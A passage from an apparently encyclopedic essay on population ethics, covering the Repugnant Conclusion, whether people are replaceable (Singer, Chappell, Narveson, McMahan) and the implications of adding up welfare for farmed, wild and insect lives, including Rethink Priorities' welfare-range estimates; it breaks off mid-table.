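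The total view satisfies all four and breaks the new condition. So total utilitarians have to accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion as well as the Repugnant Conclusion. The Very Repugnant Conclusion is the more serious objection, because it doesn't depend on what muzak and potatoes are like, and total utilitarians can't reply that nobody is harmed, since the outcome they must prefer includes people who would have been better off never existing. Their best reply is again to ask what their critics would give up instead.

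### Repugnant implications of rival views

In *Repugnant conclusions* (2021), the economist Dean Spears and the philosopher Mark Budolfson argue that critics of total utilitarianism can't avoid such conclusions either. The usual definitions of a repugnant conclusion compare two populations as if nobody else had ever lived. But every real choice leaves some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died. Spears and Budolfson think the existence of these people makes no difference to how repugnant a choice is, so they also count choices where such people exist.

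In their example for the average view, ten people already have a welfare of −10, and we can add either ten people with a welfare of 9 or 10,000 people with a welfare of one millionth of a unit.

| Choice | Average welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Add ten people at 9 | −0.5 | −10 |
| Add 10,000 people at 0.000001 | −0.01 | −99.99 |

When existing people are suffering, the average view favours adding 10,000 people whose lives are hardly worth living over adding ten people with good lives, because the larger group raises average welfare more. The total view favours adding the ten.

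Spears and Budolfson prove that a complete and transitive ranking implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion, for some choice of unaffected people, if it meets three conditions. The first is that it is impartial between people. The second is that what happens to a few people hardly matters if the rest of the population is large enough. The third is that it satisfies one of two mild conditions about equal populations, such as that more people with better lives are preferable to fewer people with worse ones when all the lives are worth living. The result covers total, average, variable-value and prioritarian views.

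Critical-level views escape that result, and so does maximin, which ranks outcomes by how well off the worst-off person is. To include these views, Spears and Budolfson also count cases in which tiny benefits go to people who exist anyway. On a critical-level view, tiny gains for enough people can outweigh both the loss of many wonderful lives and the creation of many terrible ones. On maximin, one tiny gain can be enough. If the worst-off person is at −1,000, helping her very slightly is better than creating any number of wonderful lives, even if we create people at −50 in the process.

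They conclude that since every plausible view has such implications, having them can't disqualify a view. This is right if the objection to the total view was only that it has a repugnant implication in some case. But the views still differ in how often they have such implications. On the total view, enough barely happy people are better than Small regardless of who else exists, while on the average view this holds only for some background populations. A critic can reasonably think this makes the total view worse. She can also reply that the average view's results are so bad because it lets unaffected people matter, and that this is a reason to reject the average view but doesn't make the total view more acceptable.

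### The 2021 statement

In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*. The signatories of Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, include Broome, Greaves, MacAskill, Ng, Ord and Tännsjö. They agreed on three claims:

1. A theory of population ethics isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
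2. The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
3. Other properties of a theory matter too, and may decide whether we should accept it.

The signatories did not endorse the conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy, and they took no position on whether it is desirable for a theory to avoid the conclusion. They also disagreed about why the three claims are true. Some distrust our intuitions about huge populations, and some read the impossibility theorems as arguments for the conclusion. Others doubt that the conclusion is well defined, or think it will never matter in practice because no real choice involves populations that large. Each signatory accepted at least one of the statement's arguments, but some rejected others.

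When Spears (2021) summarised the statement online, one reader agreed with every claim but thought it odd to publish it. Another saw "a problematic whiff of an appeal to authority", since the statement contained few new arguments. One critic worried that it would put junior researchers off the topic. Others replied that the old arguments were good enough and that the field had ignored them. Spears answered that the statement takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in fields such as climate research. The critics were right that 29 signatures add little to Huemer's arguments, but the signatures do show that specialists no longer treat the conclusion as an automatic refutation of total utilitarianism. Someone who knows the conclusion only by Parfit's name for it might not guess that.

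The first claim is also fairly weak, since implying the Repugnant Conclusion could be a serious objection to a theory without being enough to reject it. We would then have to weigh that objection against the objections to denying that Mixed is better than Small or that Equal is at least as good as Mixed. Parfit came to a similar view of the method late in his career, when he said it had been a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions were implausible. He kept looking for a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but he now thought he had to find the faulty step in the argument for it.

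## Whether one person can be replaced by another

The Repugnant Conclusion is about which of two populations would be better, however they came about. Armstrong also objects to how a total utilitarian might get from one population to another. He wrote in 2012 that, on the total view, killing someone painlessly and without warning is morally neutral if we also create someone equally happy. We would have to kill a billion people if doing so let us create a billion and one. The view also implies that we should kill whole families and communities at once, to avoid causing grief, and that it would be best of all to replace the human species with a slightly larger population.

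The objection applies only when someone must be killed to make room for new people. If we could create Ben without killing Ann, total wellbeing would be higher with both of them alive, so a total utilitarian would have no reason to kill her.

Philosophers have debated the problem of replacing one person with another since at least 1971, when Richard Henson claimed that utilitarians can't properly explain why killing is wrong. Peter Singer discussed replaceability in *Practical Ethics* in 1979, starting from an old defence of eating meat, and Michael Lockwood objected that Singer's position would permit killing infants painlessly in their sleep. Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism because of the Repugnant Conclusion and the objection from replaceability, which he called the Replacement Argument (quoted in Knutsson 2017).

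Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, gives the best-known image of what seems wrong with treating conscious beings as replaceable. It is like treating them as vessels, where it doesn't matter if one breaks as long as we can pour its contents into another without spilling any. He warns against taking the image too seriously, because pleasure can't exist without somebody to feel it.

### Side effects and rules

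In real life, killing someone causes grief and fear and wastes what others put into raising and educating them. A utilitarian will therefore hardly ever find that replacing someone is best.

Armstrong tried to give a realistic example in which total utilitarianism might favor killing most people in rich countries and letting the poor multiply, because the rich seem only slightly happier but use far more resources. He had to spare the farmers and scientists, and he admitted that supporting them might require most of the rest of the economy. Readers added that rich countries pay for much of the technology and aid that help the poor. The example fails as a policy, but Armstrong thought that a true total utilitarian should still wish it could work.

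We can also imagine cases without these side effects. In one of Knutsson's, everyone lives in a paradise without suffering, and someone can kill them all instantly and replace them with slightly happier beings. Nobody survives to grieve or feel unsafe. Knutsson also quotes Tännsjö, who hopes that wiser and happier beings, perhaps artificial ones, will one day take our place. Tännsjö may have a gradual and peaceful succession in mind, which most people would find far less troubling than a massacre with the same successors. But if total wellbeing is the same either way, a total utilitarian can't prefer the peaceful version.

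Some utilitarians, such as R. M. Hare, recommend firm rules for everyday life, and a rule against killing surely does more good than a habit of looking for replacements that would increase total well-being. But as with the surgeon and his five patients, this doesn't show that the killing would be wrong if it really did have the best result. The rule is also less useful in Knutsson's paradise, because it does good mainly by preserving trust, and none of the people who relied on it would be left. Pluhar (1990) reviewed several utilitarian attempts to escape the problem, including one that allowed for genuine moral rights, and concluded that they fail.

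### Whether an early death spoils a life

Armstrong's argument assumes that the welfare in a life is the sum of the welfare in its moments. A total utilitarian needn't accept this, because she adds up how well whole lives go, and a life that ends at forty may go worse than the first forty years of a longer one. Chappell (2015) suggests in *Value Receptacles* that death is bad partly because it thwarts a person's plans and projects, as well as preventing future happiness.

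Suppose there is room for only one person at a time over the next 160 years. We can let two people live for 80 years each, or we can have four people and kill each of them painlessly at 40.

| What makes a life go well | Two lives of 80 years | Four lives of 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each year adds 1 | 160 | 160 |
| Each year adds 1, and completing a life's work adds 20 | 200 | 160 |
| The same, but years before forty add 1.3 and later years 0.7 | 200 | 208 |

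If only the years count, the totals are equal, as Armstrong says. If it also matters that people complete their life's work, and they do so only after forty, the long lives are better. But if the young enjoy life more than the old, the four short lives are better, even though no one finishes their work.

A bigger bonus for completing one's work would reverse the last row, but it wouldn't protect people in general, because newcomers can complete their work too. In the middle row's version, Ann loses 60 units if she dies at forty, but if her death makes room for someone who will live to 80, the newcomer gains 100. We could instead subtract something for every thwarted project. Chappell has since argued that this harm must be limited, because otherwise it would have been better for a happy person who dies young never to have existed.

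Other ways of combining lives give different answers. If each year adds 1 and the critical level is 10, the two long lives total 140 and the four short ones 120, because 10 is subtracted for each life. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of lifetime welfare prefers the short lives, by about 25 to 18. Giving priority to the worse off therefore makes replacement more attractive.

Some utilitarians accept replaceability because they think Ann tomorrow is no more the same person as Ann today than Ben would be. On this view, killing Ann only prevents a new person from coming into existence. Chappell replies that we would then have to think of guns as a form of contraception.

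### Singer and the wish to go on living

Singer used to think utilitarians could protect people from replacement by counting preferences instead of pleasure. Most of us want to go on living, and killing us frustrates that wish along with many others. A being with no idea of itself as existing over time has no such wishes, so Singer considered it replaceable. He accepted that this includes newborn babies. In *Taking Life* he imagines parents ordering a clone of each child to supply organs later. The clones' minds never develop beyond an infant's, and they live happily until someone painlessly kills them. They would never have existed without the demand for organs. Anyone who thinks happy but merely conscious beings are replaceable has to explain what is wrong with this.

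The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart questioned Singer's defence of persons. He asked why, if other people's preferences can outweigh Ann's wish to live, the preferences of somebody we create in her place can't outweigh it too. Singer answered that creating a desire and then satisfying it is not in itself a gain. We don't make ourselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water to drink. He compared an unsatisfied preference to a debt, and said that satisfying the preference merely cancels the debt. In *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, Li discusses a similar claim about self-interest, that nobody has reason to acquire a desire just because it would be satisfied.

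Suppose each unsatisfied desire counts as a debt of 1, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. If Ann has ten important desires that she can satisfy only if she lives, killing her leaves a debt of 10. Creating someone else can't offset this, because even a person who gets everything she wants only ends at zero. Ann is therefore not replaceable. But nobody gets everything she wants. A new person who satisfies 98 of her hundred desires ends with a debt of 2, so on this view it would have been better not to create her, or almost anyone else who has ever lived.

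Singer recognised this problem and added a kind of value that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. This let him say that a universe full of love, friendship and knowledge is better than one without any conscious beings. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?*, argues that the addition makes persons replaceable again. If the newcomer's life contains 50 units of this value, they outweigh her debt of 2, so we may create her, but they also outweigh the debt of 10 that we leave by killing Ann. Singer could say that no amount of this value ever outweighs a frustrated preference, but then it would again be wrong to create almost anyone.

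McMahan also thinks the comparison with debt fits only some desires. We want water because we are going to be alive and would rather not be thirsty. Other desires, such as the desire to write a book, give us a reason to stay alive, and satisfying them makes our lives positively good. Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism for hedonism. He returned to replaceability in a 2014 book with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, but McMahan found their discussion brief and inconclusive.

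### Reasons to save and reasons to create

Chappell distinguishes more directly between saving people and creating them, giving each separate weight. On his view, we have a personal reason to help someone for her own sake, but only if she exists or will exist whatever we do. We also have an impersonal reason to make the world better, which can include creating people. Both are reasons to save Ann, but only the impersonal one is a reason to create Ben. This would explain why paying for fertility treatment is no substitute for buying bednets that save children from malaria, even if the treatment produces as many happy years.

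On the total view, a unit of welfare counts equally whether it goes to someone who exists anyway or to someone we might create. Chappell is most comfortable with giving the created person's welfare a weight of about 0.5, but says he could easily come to accept anything from about 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose we could kill a billion people and create a billion and one, each of whom would gain as much welfare as each victim would lose. At a weight of 0.5, this would be clearly wrong, and we would need to create more than two billion people to justify the killing.

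The proposal therefore makes replacement harder to justify but does not rule it out. If c is 0.5 and every year counts equally, a newborn with eighty good years ahead counts as much as a forty-year-old with forty left. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, objects that total utilitarianism could require us to let enormous burdens fall on everyone now alive so that the far future contains very many happy people. Halving the weight of those future people would only double the number needed to justify those burdens.

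The weights also change once somebody exists. Suppose we can either spare Ann a loss of 6 or prevent the birth of Moe, whose life would be at −10. If Moe's suffering counts for half before he exists, we should help Ann. But after his birth it counts in full, and we will regret our choice, as we could have predicted. Chappell (2016), in *Rethinking the Asymmetry*, suggests that we could discount only the good in possible lives, because we shouldn't do what we can foresee regretting. This fixes Moe's case, but the theory now needs a weight for possible people, a rule about who counts as existing anyway and a principle about regret. It also no longer has a single ranking of outcomes, because the ranking depends on who exists when we choose.

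McMahan similarly separates saving people from creating them, but he thinks the reason to save someone also depends on her psychology. Ann's memories, plans and character connect her closely to the person she will be in twenty years, so she has a strong interest in surviving until then. A newborn has hardly any such connections to its future self. McMahan therefore thinks that creating a healthier child can sometimes take priority over the interest of a newborn with a short and difficult life ahead, when the parents can't have both.

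### Neutrality about creating people

On Narveson's view, no number of new people can make up for killing Ann. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* quotes his slogan from 1973: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Killing Ann is a loss to her, and on this view creating Ben adds nothing to offset that loss.

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, imagines a country called Fervia. Its king announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to rise, because a city of very happy Martians will soon join the kingdom. The average will go up, but none of the original Fervians will be any happier. Narveson thought that people make the same mistake when they say that a couple can increase the general happiness just by having a happy child. We have a duty to keep our promises, but we needn't make as many promises as possible.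 In the same way, he thought, we have duties to people but no duty to create more of them. He called the size of the population a matter of taste, apart from its effects on people who exist anyway.

Narveson still thought it wrong to have a child who will be miserable. In his view, our duty is to make people as happy as we can if they exist, and not to inflict misery on them. A couple who knowingly have a miserable child inflict misery on someone, but a couple who don't have a happy child fail nobody. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, remark that philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to give this asymmetry an adequate theoretical defence.

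Singer uses an example of Parfit's against neutrality. A pregnant woman can take a pill that will prevent her child from having a serious disability. Another woman, who isn't yet pregnant, can avoid the same disability by waiting three months before she conceives, though she will then have a different child. Not waiting seems as wrong as not taking the pill. Yet the woman who doesn't wait harms nobody, because her child has a life worth living and could not have existed without the disability. So we seem to care about how well a possible child's life would have gone. McMahan agrees, but notes that each woman has one child whatever she does, so the example doesn't show that creating someone matters as much as saving someone. Few people would think it as important to create a person who will live to 60 as to save a 20-year-old who will then live to 80, although each adds 60 years of life.

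Broome found a more basic difficulty. Suppose that adding Ben makes the world neither better nor worse, whether his welfare is 40 or 60. A world with Ben at 60 is better than the same world with Ben at 40, so, as with Maya's two careers, "neither better nor worse" can't mean "exactly as good". Broome argued that this kind of neutrality can cancel out real losses. His argument applies to replacement like this:

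| World | Ann's lifetime welfare | Ben's lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 80 | Never exists |
| Both | 80 | 40 |
| Swap | 40 | 80 |

In Alone, only Ann exists. Both adds Ben, and in Swap we kill Ann at forty to make room for him. Since adding Ben is neutral, Alone is no better than Both. Both and Swap are equally good, since they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Alone is therefore no better than Swap, and killing Ann to make room for Ben doesn't make the world worse. Neutrality was supposed to prevent this conclusion. Narveson could reply that Alone is better than Swap, because Swap is worse for Ann and nobody is worse off in Alone. But if Alone is better than Swap and Swap is as good as Both, then Alone should be better than Both, which means that adding Ben isn't neutral.

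Neutrality about happy lives also has an odd result when some lives are bad. *Population Ethics* describes a world where nearly everyone has an excellent life, but a rare disease makes a few people's lives not worth living. If the happy lives add no value, an empty world would be better.

Chappell imagines that a colony of flourishing people will come into existence in a distant realm unless you eat a particular apple. Most of us would think you should leave the apple alone. He thinks we are free not to have children because pregnancy and parenthood demand so much of us, just as we may keep some of our money even though giving it to the poor would do good. That lets him keep most of neutrality's appeal without denying that happy lives have value.

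### What we could owe to people who never exist

Some people defend the total view by saying that possible people would prefer to exist, so we owe it to them to create them. Armstrong thinks that anyone can reject this without contradiction, because people who never exist have no preferences. We can ask someone whether she would like to exist only once she already does, and by then the question is whether to kill her rather than whether to create her.

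Armstrong also asks how we could work out what possible people want. Some of them would be mothers who want to exist only if their children do, or prisoners who would rather leave the rest of their world behind. Others would prefer not to exist as long as certain other people do. If the universe is infinite, every possible person may already exist somewhere, and it isn't clear whether that would be enough or we would owe them an existence nearby. We also rule out possible people whenever we make a choice, since someone who takes one job will never become the person who would have taken the other. He asks whether this means we should lead double lives.

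These questions are hard to answer for anyone who thinks that possible people have claims on us. Ingmar Persson comes close to this view by holding that non-existence is worse for merely possible people than existing with a good life. Bykvist and Campbell reply in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons* that his argument has false premises and is invalid as it stands. But total utilitarians don't need such claims. They can say that the world is better with Ben's happy life in it, and that nobody suffers an injustice if he never exists.

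### Whether adding up welfare is to blame

The image of the vessels suggests that utilitarians care about happiness but not about the people who have it. Chappell imagines Connie, who has enough antidote to save one of two poison victims. She is indifferent about which one she saves, as if she were choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie is wrong to value only total welfare. A better utilitarian would value each person's welfare separately, for that person's sake, so she would feel torn and would regret the death of the person she couldn't save.

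This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians can't care about individuals, but it still allows them to replace people. A utilitarian who values Ann for her own sake may still kill her to make room for a happier person, and regret it. To reach a different verdict, the utilitarian has to count Ann's existence as a reason to keep her. The philosopher G. A. Cohen similarly thought that we should cherish existing valuable things of any kind and, within limits, prefer keeping them to replacing them with something better. *Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (2008) reports the reply that something must explain this preference, perhaps the thing's mere existence or its history with us.

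One-for-one replacement depends mainly on the assumption that it makes no difference whose welfare we produce, or whether we extend a life or start a new one. Adding up welfare doesn't by itself make people replaceable in this way, since Narveson could add up the gains and losses of only those who exist anyway, and Chappell can add up everyone's welfare after giving possible people less weight. Averaging welfare can also allow replacement. Suppose Ann would have a lifetime welfare of 80 if she lived on, but we kill her, which leaves her with 40, and create Ben, who has 130. The average rises from 80 to 85. McMahan agrees that counting preferences instead of pleasure doesn't affect whether people are replaceable, because what matters is whether our reasons are impersonal.

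If each possible person has any fixed weight, the summed weight of enough of them will exceed Ann's. We can prevent this by giving possible people no weight, by limiting how much new lives can be worth in total, or by accepting a constraint against killing that doesn't depend on the totals. McMahan chooses the constraint, and this is one of his reasons for rejecting every form of utilitarianism. He doesn't think the constraint is absolute, so replacing a person could be permissible in some extreme case, but he doesn't expect such a case to arise.

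## What adding up welfare implies for animals

Singer's discussion of replaceability began with farm animals, and most of what total utilitarianism implies about people also applies to these animals. A pig has welfare because its life can go well or badly for it. Bentham argued in 1789 that an animal's capacity to suffer is what matters, not its ability to reason or talk. Singer's principle of equal consideration likewise implies that a calf's pain counts as much as a child's if the two pains are equally bad.

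Many people think the best thing about total utilitarianism is that it counts the welfare of animals. Kant held that only rational beings matter in their own right, and that we should avoid cruelty to animals because it makes us more willing to harm people. A utilitarian can give the more obvious explanation, that cruelty is wrong because it hurts the animal. But the same impartiality extends to carp and perhaps to flies, and there are a great many of both. *Utilitarianism and Nonhuman Animals* concludes that large animals such as elephants matter more on average, while small ones such as ants might matter more in total.

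### The logic of the larder

People who eat meat sometimes say they do farm animals a favour, because nobody would breed pigs if nobody ate pork. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen remarked that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon.

On the total view, this is a good argument if the animals have good lives. Suppose a farm raises a thousand pigs a year, each with a life worth 2 units of welfare, and slaughters them painlessly. Closing the farm removes 2,000 units a year, not counting what the diners lose. Unless some other use of the land would produce more welfare, a total utilitarian should want the farm to stay open and more farms like it to open.

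Henry Salt, an English campaigner for animals, called this reasoning "the logic of the larder" in 1914 and replied that it compares existence with non-existence. Someone who is alive can be glad to be alive, but before a pig exists there is nobody to benefit. In his view, once the pig exists, we owe it decent treatment, and having bred it gives us no right to kill it.

Salt was right that we can't do a favour to a pig that doesn't exist. But a total utilitarian need only claim that the world is better with a happy pig in it, just as it is better with Ben in it. To answer this, Salt's defenders have to either deny that new happy lives add value, which faces all the difficulties of Narveson's neutrality, or hold that killing the pig is wrong even when total welfare is higher.

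Utilitarians who oppose eating meat usually say that most farmed animals don't have good lives. If a farm raises 1,000 pigs a year and each pig's life is worth −2, the farm produces 2,000 units of misery a year and we should close it. This is a strong argument against the crowded sheds in which farmers now raise tens of billions of chickens a year. It doesn't apply to farms where the animals do well, so vegans who object to using animals at all get support from the theory only while conditions are bad.

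### Whether most wild lives are bad

Most animals don't live on farms, and many species have far more young than can survive. Suppose a pair of frogs lays 2,000 eggs over a lifetime. If the number of frogs is stable, an average of two young survive to breed and the other 1,998 die early. If each survivor's life is worth 50 and each short life is worth −1, the total is 100 − 1,998 = −1,898. The total is still negative if each short life is worth only −0.06.

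Ng argued along these lines in 1995, and the philosopher Oscar Horta did so in 2010, against the common picture of nature as a happy place. If they are right, a total utilitarian has to regard wild nature as a great evil, perhaps the greatest. Clearing a rainforest might then be an improvement, if fewer animals lived there afterwards and nothing else changed. It might even have been better if life had never appeared on Earth.

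The total depends on when young animals begin to feel anything. If only a hundred of the frogs' young live that long, and their lives are worth −0.5 each, the total is 50. Ng also had a mathematical model in which evolution produces more suffering than enjoyment, but in 2019 he and Zach Groff reported an error in it. The corrected model doesn't settle which is greater. A participant in the online discussion of *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* doubted that the way animals die could outweigh the rest of their lives, because he would give up at most about a week of life to avoid a painful but brief death. He guessed that an ordinary day in the wild is close to neutral.

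That last doubt is stronger for a deer than for a tadpole, which may have only a few days of life to weigh against its death. Nobody has measured the balance of good and bad experiences for any large group of wild animals. A total utilitarian therefore has a reason to find out more before trying to shrink or expand wild nature. If the balance turned out to be bad, she would have no objection in principle to eliminating wild nature, while someone who values wilderness or living species for their own sake would.

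### Weights between species

Adding a hen's welfare to a human's requires a common scale, which is much harder to establish between a human and a hen than between two humans. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has made the most detailed attempt. It assumed that welfare consists of pleasure and pain and that equal amounts count equally whoever has them. It then estimated each species' welfare range, the difference between the best and the worst that a member of the species can feel at any one moment.

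Nobody can measure how intense a hen's pain is, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They considered what pleasure and pain do for an animal, such as helping it learn or choose. They listed more than 90 traits that might go with stronger feelings, searched the scientific literature for each trait in 11 farmed species, and combined the results in several models, on a scale where a human's range of welfare is 1. They then adjusted the figures for the chance that a species feels nothing at all, and for the possibility that some animals have more moments of experience per second than humans do.

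| Species | Median estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The figure for chickens compares feelings at a moment. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, because people live much longer. An animal with a welfare range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80.

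The estimates matter most when we choose between helping people and helping animals. Suppose a hen in a conventional cage is half as badly off as she could be, and a cage-free barn would reduce this to a quarter. If her welfare range is a tenth of a human's, the move is worth 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 healthy human years for each year she spends there. Moving forty hens for a year would then do as much good as giving someone an extra year of healthy life. It would take twelve hens at the median estimate for chickens, about five at the 95th percentile, and 2,000 at the 5th.

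Brobin (2026) argues in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that even these wide ranges imply more knowledge than we have. The estimates depend heavily on a model that counts how many of 48 traits a species has. The model treats each trait as either present or absent, so shrimp and bonobos both score for being social, although bonobos have far more complicated social lives. A species can also score low because nobody has studied it. If some traits multiply each other's effects, adding them up is the wrong method.

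The philosopher Bob Fischer, who edited the project's 2024 book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, agreed with all of this. He called the models "toy models" and said he had never taken the precise numbers very seriously. Correcting for missing research would raise some estimates, and treating traits as matters of degree would lower others. In *New Open Access Book*, his announcement of the book, he stands by a looser conclusion, that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours.

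Fischer's case for that conclusion depends on where the burden of proof lies. He thinks that if only pleasure and pain matter, we should assume that species are similar until we have evidence that they differ. Someone who already expects a hen to feel much less than a person will find little in the literature to change her mind. Rethink Priorities thinks that dropping the assumption that only pleasure and pain matter would lower the estimates by not much more than two thirds, which is less than she might hope.

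### Ten quintillion insects

The Smithsonian Institution has estimated that about ten quintillion (10¹⁹) insects are alive at any time. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity for welfare, together they would have as much capacity as ten trillion humans, over a thousand times the number alive today. The millionth is only an illustration, but humanity's total capacity would exceed that of the insects only if each insect had less than about a billionth of a human's.

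One way to see how much depends on the weight is to base it on neurons. A human has about 86 billion of them and a fruit fly about 140,000. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Brobin's essay, proposed making an animal's welfare range proportional to its number of neurons raised to some power. He considered powers from 0 to 2 reasonable, and found that 0.188 fits the estimates in Fischer's book quite well. If every insect were like a fruit fly, the insects would count as follows:

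| Power | Weight of one insect | Humans with the same total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.188 | 0.08 | about 800 quadrillion |
| 1 | 0.0000016 | 16 trillion |
| 2 | 0.0000000000026 | 26 million |

So insects in total may matter vastly more than humanity, or much less than the people of a single large country. The number of neurons may also be the wrong measure, since, as Brobin notes, many neurons may have more to do with tasks like arithmetic than with feeling.

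In *Moral Circle Explosion*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo (2022) argues that we owe at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo 2023) extends Parfit's argument across species by replacing the people in his crowded world with ants whose lives are slightly good. A total utilitarian choosing between a small population of happy humans and an ant population with more pleasure in total would have to choose the ants.

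Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory. He expects us to find it implausible even if it is true, because we favour our own species and have trouble grasping large numbers. But he doubts that we should start breeding ants. We know much less about giving ants good lives than about giving humans good lives, and we don't know whether the average ant's life is good or bad. And if humanity has to survive for anyone to look after other species in the far future, helping people now may do the most for insects later. Sebo admits that this last reason replaces one surprising conclusion with another, that people matter partly as future caretakers of ants.

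Adding up welfare could affect decisions we already face. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so climate change may produce a world with more of them. Hardly anyone who worries about climate change is concerned with whether these animals have good lives. But if their numbers do grow, Sebo argues, whether the effects of climate change are good or bad overall while there are more of them could depend mainly on that.

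The same problem arises with microbes. Suppose each of a septillion (10²⁴) microbes has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to feel anything and, if it can, a billionth of a person's capacity for welfare. Together, their expected capacity would equal that of a billion people. Sebo calls the resulting duty to put microbes first "Pascal's bugging". Ignoring tiny probabilities would avoid this duty, but insects would still count, because Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the chance that bees or silkworms are sentient below 1 per cent.

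Switching to another formula for adding up welfare doesn't do much to reduce the weight given to insects. The average and critical-level views differ from the total view only when population size changes, so improving the lives of existing insects is just as important on all three. Giving priority to the worse off makes insects count for more. If we add the square roots of welfare levels, for example, an insect with a millionth of a human's welfare counts for a thousandth of a human. MacAskill's limit on the value of near-copies would cap how much happy ants could outweigh us, but it would also make the suffering of most ants count for almost nothing.

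*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) argues that if certain ethical principles are correct, humanity deserves "radical deprioritization". The paper points out that some people will find this absurd enough to reject any principle that requires it. Whether they should depends partly on which principle they would have to give up. If insects can suffer, it would be arbitrary to deny that they matter at all because they aren't human. People could instead deny that tiny amounts of welfare add up to something enormous, which is also how one can justify rescuing Jones from the transmitter room, but this has the same drawbacks here as in that case.

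### Creatures that are cheaper to make happy

Keeping humans happy takes a lot of resources. If the aim is to get as much welfare as possible from limited resources, some other animal may produce more of it. O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, uses mice as an example. A person eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food would feed 600 mice. Even if a person enjoys a meal a hundred times as much as a mouse does, the mice together get six times as much pleasure from the food. If a mouse's welfare range is a quarter of ours, which O'Brien infers from the estimates for pigs and chickens, 600 mice have the same total capacity for welfare as 150 people.

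A commenter on *What is a welfare range?* compared Rethink Priorities' median estimates with how much each species eats. Per calorie, pigs have about half as much capacity for welfare as humans, chickens about 2.5 times as much, shrimp about 84 times and bees nearly 5,000 times. On these figures, humans would be a poor choice for someone trying to maximize total welfare, though food is only one of the resources animals need, and an animal with a wide welfare range may still live miserably.

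Huemer doubted that total utilitarians would ever have to aim for a crowded world of barely happy people, because overcrowding could lower the total. O'Brien replies that this reassurance doesn't extend to animals. We already breed small animals in enormous numbers, and controlling how mice reproduce is easier and much less objectionable than controlling how people do. The best world on the total view might therefore contain very many well-kept mice and only as many humans as it takes to look after them, or no humans if machines could do that job.

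A utilitarian can answer that people are capable of much more welfare than this allows. One critic in the discussion of *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values* would trade about a million mice for one human, and doubts that a human takes a million times the resources to keep. At that rate, 600 mice are worth less than a thousandth of a person, so the comparison strongly favours humans. But this result depends on the exchange rate, and Rethink Priorities' estimates suggest a very different one. Counting friendship, music and understanding as part of welfare would make the critic's rate easier to defend. O'Brien notes that it might lead instead to a world with as many humans as possible and hardly any other animals, which is not very appealing either.

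Replacing existing people with mice would also involve killing those people or preventing them from having children, and every objection to replacing one person with another applies here too. But the implication about mice holds even if nobody exists yet and we are only choosing whom to create.

### Giving complex values precedence

*Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, by the pseudonymous Ghatanathoah, seeks a theory that would never favor the mice. It proposes that we should create beings with complex, humanlike values rather than beings that care about only one thing, such as pleasure, even if the simpler beings would have more total welfare. On this view, once a simple creature exists, its welfare matters and we should look after it, which is a reason not to create it.

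He began with three judgements about whom to create:

1. Humans with a total welfare of 50 are better than animals with a total of 100, if the animals can feel only pleasure and pain.
2. It is bad to create the humans at 50 if we have to create suffering animals at −75 along with them.
3. If we can't create humans, it is good to create happy animals at 100 along with suffering animals at −75, since the total is 25.

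Together these judgements almost form a circle. The happy and suffering animals together are better than nothing. By the first judgement, replacing the happy animals with humans seems to be an improvement, but the resulting combination of humans and suffering animals is worse than nothing. The circle is complete if humans are still a better choice than happy animals when the suffering animals are there too, which separability implies.

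Ghatanathoah removed the circular ranking by adding a rule that a population with a negative total is never better than one with a positive total. The population of humans and suffering animals totals −25, and the population made up of the two groups of animals totals 25, so the animal population now ranks higher. He saw that the rule could have strange results. If the humans and the suffering animals already existed, and the humans had no way to help, the humans might have a duty to create many happy animals just to bring the total above zero, even though this would do nothing for the animals in pain.

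The critic with the million-to-one exchange rate objected that the rule makes our choices depend on animals we can't affect. With Ghatanathoah's numbers, suppose that happy animals with a total welfare of 100 may or may not live in a distant galaxy:

| Choice | Total without the distant animals | Total with them |
|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | 0 | 100 |
| Create humans at 50 and suffering animals at −75 | −25 | 75 |

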